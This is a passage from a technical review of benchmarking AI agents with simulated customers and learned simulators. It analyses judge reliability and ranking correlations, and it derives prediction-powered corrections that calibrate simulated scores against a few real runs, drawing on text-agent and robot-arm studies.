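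The share of failures among the conversations that the judge found satisfactory rose from 43.6% to 66.7%. Part of this rise came from the customer making the tasks harder, because a judge of unchanged skill accepts more failures when there are more of them. With the first customer, the published rates imply that the judge was about 2.7 times as likely to accept a successful conversation as a failed one. At the same ratio, the lower success rate alone would have raised the share to about 58%, which accounts for roughly 14 of the 23 points. The other 9 could mean that the judge became worse at distinguishing success from failure, but with so few conversations they could also be chance.

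A separate test reran 25 agents on 114 retail tasks each with GPT-5.4 as the customer. The rank correlation of 0.93 given earlier comes from this test. It had been 0.94 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, and *GAUGE* concludes that the order of the agents held. Each figure appears to compare the judge's ranking with the program's for one customer. If so, the figures show that the judge still tracks verified success when the customer changes, but not that the agents ranked in the same order with both customers.

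A third test in *GAUGE* directly compares verified rankings of the 12 configurations with the benchmark's default customer and with six personalities, such as impatient, distracted or suspicious. The personalities cut average success from 0.47 to 0.27, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.83. But the four crippled configurations came last in both rankings, which would produce a correlation of about 0.7 even if the order of the other eight were random. The test is therefore good evidence that broken agents still rank last when the customer changes, but weak evidence that the order of working agents stays the same.

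### Is one fixed customer a fair test?

Every agent talks to the same simulated customer, so if that customer is too polite or too forthcoming, all the agents benefit. This may matter little to a developer who only wants to compare agents, since errors that are similar for every agent leave the ranking intact. There is some direct evidence for this. *MirrorBench* (2026) reports that an earlier study, SimulatorArena, found a strong rank correlation between simulated and human evaluations of assistants, although only for maths tutoring and document writing.

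However, "the same customer" means the same model and instructions, not the same messages, because the customer responds to what each agent writes. It may also treat some agents better than others. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and compared the results with those from people talking to GPT-5.2. For four of the five simulated customers they tried, the ECE changed by less than 3 points. For the fifth, GPT-3.5-turbo, it fell from 33.9 to 10.5. The 10.5 is not a true error, since no people talked to the Gemini agent, but such a large change suggests that this customer treated the two agents very differently. Using it to compare them would probably have been misleading.

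A fixed customer can also fail to test the skill on which the agents differ. If one agent asks good questions and another doesn't, a customer who volunteers everything at the start will make them look alike. Jain and Sandhu's results make this plausible, but they tested only one agent, so they could not measure the effect on a ranking.

The most direct evidence on rankings comes from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They took 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and design files, and replayed them with simulated users. They then ranked nine agents by how often the simulated user accepted the work or asked for corrections, and compared this with a ranking from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent. The best simulated user, from SimulatorArena, had a Kendall's tau of 0.67, meaning it put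 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. The one that behaved most like real users overall reached 0.44, or 26 pairs, and a random order would do at least that well about 6% of the time. The real and simulated rankings both measure users' reactions, which *GAUGE* found can be a poor guide to whether the work was done.

A simulated user can fail to distinguish between agents. In one pair of replays, the user had asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and banner. One agent produced the image files, while the other only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results perfect.

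Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested whether existing quality measures would detect a biased simulated user, which they instructed to excuse one agent's errors and praise its work. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four existing sets of measures detected it, because each conversation still looked natural. Their own measure, which compares the simulated ranking with the one from real users, did detect the bias, but it was barely better than guessing when only a tenth of the conversations were biased.

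## Correcting simulated scores with a few real runs

A method that works from logs alone, such as ADWM, does not show how far its estimates are from the true scores. A developer who can do a few dozen real runs can use them to estimate the simulator's average error and subtract it from the simulated score. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The corrected score is right on average no matter how bad the simulator is, but the simulated runs make it more precise only if they help predict which tasks the agent will complete.

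### The paired correction

The agent attempts *N* tasks in the simulator only. It attempts another *n* tasks, drawn at random from the same pool, in both the simulator and the real environment. With *s* for a simulated result and *r* for a real one, the corrected success rate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - s_i)$$

The first term is the simulated success rate, and the second is the average of the real score minus the simulated score on the paired tasks. Over many random draws of tasks, the first term averages *S* and the second averages *R* − *S*, so their sum averages *R*, the real success rate.

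Suppose an agent completes 520 of 1,000 tasks in the simulator. On 50 paired tasks, it completes 25 in the simulator and 20 in the real environment, with 18 completed in both. The simulated success rate on the paired tasks is 10 points too high, so the corrected success rate is 52% minus 10 points, or 42%.

The two groups of tasks are independent, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_s^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_s}{n}$$

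Here $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the variances of the real and simulated results across tasks, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between them. Adding simulated runs shrinks only the first term. Averaging the *n* real results alone would give a variance of $\sigma_r^2/n$. If $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_s$ are equal, the corrected score has a lower variance than this only when $\rho$ is above 0.5.

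A weight $\lambda$ avoids this problem:

$$\hat R_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i + \lambda\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j s_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\Big)$$

This version starts from the real results and adjusts them if the paired tasks were easier or harder in the simulator than the rest. As *PPI++* (2023) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and 0 ignores the simulator. The variance is now

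$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_r^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_s + \lambda^2\sigma_s^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma_s^2}{N}$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight, and substituting that weight gives the lowest variance:

$$\lambda^* = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_s}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat R_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}\Big(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\Big)$$

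With unlimited simulated runs, the variance falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, and so does the number of real runs the developer needs for the same precision. The table compares the two versions, assuming $\sigma_r = \sigma_s$.

| Correlation across tasks | Change in variance, plain correction | Change in variance, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +40% | −9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | −25% |
| 0.7 | −40% | −49% |
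| 0.9 | −80% | −81% |

In the example, the correlation is 0.65 and the best weight is 0.61.

| Estimate | Success rate | Standard error (points) | Real tasks needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated tasks alone | 52.0% | 1.6 | – |
| 50 real tasks alone | 40.0% | 6.9 | 50 |
| Plain correction | 42.0% | 6.0 | 66 |
| Best weight | 41.2% | 5.3 | 84 |

The simulated score has by far the smallest standard error, but that error reflects only chance in which tasks were sampled, and the score is probably about 10 points too high. Running unlimited simulated tasks would reduce the weighted estimate's standard error only from 5.3 to 5.2 points, because almost all of that error comes from having only 50 real runs.

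A developer may not have 1,000 tasks to simulate. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that agent benchmarks often contain only dozens or hundreds. With 50 paired tasks and 150 others, the factor *N*/(*N* + *n*) is 0.75, so a quarter of the possible benefit is lost.

The choice of paired tasks matters more. If the tester picks tasks that look interesting, the average difference between simulated and real scores on them may not hold for the rest, and the estimate is no longer unbiased. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines the correction with deliberately chosen cases, but the tester then has to weight the results to undo the effect of that choice.

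### SureSim and robot arms

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the plain correction on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. Their method, SureSim, uses a physics program instead of a learned simulator. They gathered about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the simulation-only runs, they took about 2,100 other objects from an existing library. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

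They evaluated two control policies with 60 paired trials each. One was trained only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general robot model they had fine-tuned on seven objects.

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, many objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
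| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last test, π0 had an average real score of 0.98, so there was almost no variation for the simulator to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores, and no version of SureSim did better than using the real trials alone. The best weight for the simulated scores would have been close to zero.

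In the first two tests, the variances suggest possible savings of 48% and 35%, well above what Badithela and colleagues achieved. One likely reason is that they wanted confidence intervals that hold for any number of trials, and such intervals are wider. They also tried a weighted method that estimates its own variance from the data. Its intervals were sometimes narrower, but in tests on artificial data they contained the true average less often than they should have, especially as the number of simulated runs grew. For a tester with only 50 pairs, the standard errors in the example above are therefore probably somewhat too small.

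The results also show the risk of drawing tasks from different pools. For π0 in four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The correction assumes this gap is due to chance. If the library objects are harder, the corrected score is about 5 points too low for the objects that Badithela and colleagues wanted to test.

A weak correlation can sometimes be improved. In *Sim2Val* (2025), a four-legged robot's errors in following speed commands had a correlation of only 0.07 between simulation and reality. The researchers used some of the paired runs to learn a function that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed, then used its predictions in place of the raw simulated results. This lowered the variance by about 6%. The paper equates this with running 38% more real tests, but by the usual formula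 it is equivalent to only about 6% more.

### Learned video simulators for robots

Some robot simulators, like the simulators for text agents, are learned models. They predict the next camera images from the robot's movements, and the policy chooses its next movement from those images.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind fine-tuned its video generator Veo 2 to predict the views of four cameras. The team ran eight versions of a policy in this simulator on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, then compared the results with real trials. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including tests in altered scenes. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

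The study's correlation of 0.86 is between real and simulated success for the strongest version alone, across conditions such as a new background or an unfamiliar object. It is therefore evidence that the simulator can predict which changes make a task harder for one policy, but not that it can rank policies. The simulated success rates were again too low. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people judged the videos.

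Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, tested eight policies in 4,186 simulated episodes of 30 seconds each. GPT-4o scored each video from 0 to 5 for progress, including partial credit if the simulation broke down after the robot had reached the object. These scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with results from RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. Simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the two correlations were 0.944 and 0.876. Partial credit makes the ranking more accurate, but the resulting score does not estimate how often a policy succeeds.

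Some high correlations come from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between simulated and real success rates for six policies, but the simulator received the actions from each real session, so the policies never had to react to a simulated image. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) uses the same kind of test and notes that it measures how well a simulator predicts the outcome of fixed actions, not how a policy would behave inside the simulator.

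Even with fixed actions, success rates can be wrong. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier video simulators tended to show the robot completing a task after a failed grasp, which made weak policies look better than they were. Its own simulator cut the average error in success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a physics program. The Veo simulator erred in the opposite direction, so a developer can't assume that learned simulators are generally too lenient or too strict.

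### What carries over to language-model agents

The formulas apply to any test with paired results. Pairing is easier for text benchmarks than for robots, because the tester can give the agent the same task in the simulator and the real environment without modelling objects or matching the lighting. The correlations measured on robots don't carry over to text agents, though. A slightly wrong image may not affect a grasp, but one missing product can make a shopping task impossible, and a text agent may depend on a database that it never sees.

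The correlations across robot policies also can't be used in the variance formula. A correlation of 0.989 between the average scores of eight policies does not mean that simulation can replace 98% of real trials, because $\rho$ in the formula measures agreement across tasks for one agent. The two can differ greatly. In the WebShop simulator of Li and colleagues, the rank correlation across seven agents was 0.93. The counts that Huang and colleagues published for the same simulator imply much lower correlations across tasks:

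| Agent in WebShop | Correlation across tasks | Change in variance, plain correction | Change in variance, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 | +47% | −2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | +21% | −18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.37 | +34% | −14% |

These figures assume unlimited simulated runs. For all three agents, the plain correction is less precise than the real runs alone. With the best weight, 1,000 simulated tasks and 50 paired ones give an estimate for Qwen3-32B about as precise as 57 real tasks would. Running simulations only to improve this estimate would be worthwhile if a simulated run took less than about 1/140 of the resources of a real one. That is unlikely for a web store, since the agent's own model has to run either way, but it is plausible where a single real action takes days. A developer who has already run the simulations to compare agents can get the small improvement without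 running more.

Random variation between runs also limits the correlation. The agent in the earlier example completes 40% of tasks in each of two real runs and 30% in both, so the correlation between the runs is only 0.58. Even a simulator as good as a second real run would therefore save just 34% of the real testing. A simulator that gave the agent's exact chance of success on every task would save 58%. Averaging several simulated attempts at each task can bring a simulator closer to that limit by removing some of the random variation from its results. Badithela and colleagues did something similar by averaging simulated runs from 20 slightly different starting positions.

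No one seems to have published a test of the paired correction for scoring a language-model agent in a learned simulator, though some researchers already have the necessary data. For example, the tests in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* produced paired results for every task, but the paper reports average success rates rather than the correlation between the paired results.

In the closest application, Yang and colleagues adjust predicted scores with a few real ones to train research agents. This makes the training signal more accurate, but the method is not designed to give an unbiased success rate for a finished agent.

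Another approach shortens the real runs. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the first part of a run whether the agent will succeed, and stops the run once the outcome seems clear. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, it stopped about 35% of runs early, cut 26% of the steps, and changed each agent's measured success rate by an average of 1.1 points. It learns from the logs of earlier agents, so it may work less well for an agent that behaves differently.

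### A mixed protocol

The evidence supports using the simulator to narrow the choice of agents and then real runs to choose among those left, although nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on language-model agents.

1. Before testing anything, draw a random set of tasks and reserve it for the final comparison.
2. Run every candidate on the other tasks in the simulator, rank the candidates, and drop those far behind.
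3. If the real environment can be reset, replay the leaders' simulated successes there to check whether the simulator is too lenient.
4. Run the top agents, and any others too close to separate from them, on the reserved tasks in both the simulator and the real environment.
5. Calculate a corrected score for each finalist from its own pairs.

It is hard to say how far an agent must trail in the simulator before it is safe to drop. *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (2024) studies how to find the best option by combining biased tests that use few resources with accurate tests that use more. It assumes that the tester knows the largest possible bias. If no simulated score is off by more than *b* points, an agent that leads by more than 2*b* points in the simulator must also lead in the real environment. But the ScienceWorld simulator of Li and colleagues was off by as much as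 20 points, so a guarantee would require a lead of more than 40 points, which would rule out few candidates.

A smaller margin may be enough in practice. In Li and colleagues' WebShop and ScienceWorld results, the Qwen simulators correctly ordered every pair of agents whose simulated scores differed by more than 11 points. This result is based on only 42 pairs from seven agents, so the 11-point margin is a starting point.

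Running a second simulator can help identify the comparisons that need real runs. When Hu and colleagues switched between two capable simulators, the top three agents kept their order, and all four reversals were between mid-ranked agents with similar scores. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested the idea more directly with six language models that simulated survey respondents in 12 countries. After Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement between models, the share of wrong estimates among the rest fell from 63.7% to 54.8%, counting only the comparisons that the data could settle. The share stayed high because the models make many of the same errors, which disagreement can't reveal.

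The final comparison should use the same tasks for every finalist. To compare agents A and B, the tester can apply the correction to the difference between their results on each task. Errors that affect both agents equally then cancel before the correction, and differences in task difficulty add less noise.

Most of this protocol's benefit comes from using the simulator to reduce the number of candidates. Suppose a developer has 20 candidates and can do 300 real runs. Dividing the runs equally gives each agent 15, and at a success rate near 40% the standard error is about 13 points. If the simulator cuts the candidates to three, each gets 100 real runs and the standard error is 4.9 points. Adding the weighted correction with 1,000 simulated tasks lowers it to 4.6 points if the correlation is 0.37, or to 3.8 if it is 0.65. However, the simulator may eliminate the best agent, and the correction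 can't reverse that.

Fresh pairs also correct most of the selection bias in the winner's simulated score, because they measure how much the simulator inflates that particular agent's score. The remaining bias comes from the agent's luck on the simulated tasks used to choose it. It is small with 1,000 tasks, and the tester can avoid it by simulating new tasks.

### Recalibrating for each new agent

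Measuring the simulator's error once and subtracting it from every later agent's score would take fewer real runs. Zerhoudi found that this can work for simulated survey respondents. Measuring the error for each question in seven countries and subtracting it from the estimates for five others lowered the average error from 0.194 to 0.129. Subtracting errors measured on unrelated questions made the estimates worse.

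The results of Li and colleagues allow a similar check for agents, in which each of the seven agents' simulated success rates is corrected by the average error of the other six. This lowers the mean absolute gap between simulated and real success rates from 8.4 to 5.8 points in WebShop but raises it from 8.5 to 10.3 points in ScienceWorld. The other agents' errors are a useful guide only in WebShop, where all the errors have the same sign. In ScienceWorld, using GPT-4-turbo's error to correct Claude Sonnet 4.5's simulated score would lower it from 45.6% to 32.4%, further from Claude's real success rate of 66.0%.

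In a set of media experiments discussed in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026), the raw responses of simulated people recovered only 39% of the effect measured on real people, and calibration against human data closed the gap. But calibration gives the right answer for a new experiment only if simulated and human responses are related in the same way there. Persson notes that this assumption is hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful. For agents, the equivalent case is a new model that behaves unlike the ones already tested. The only way to check the old correction is then to run the new model in both the simulator and the real environment.
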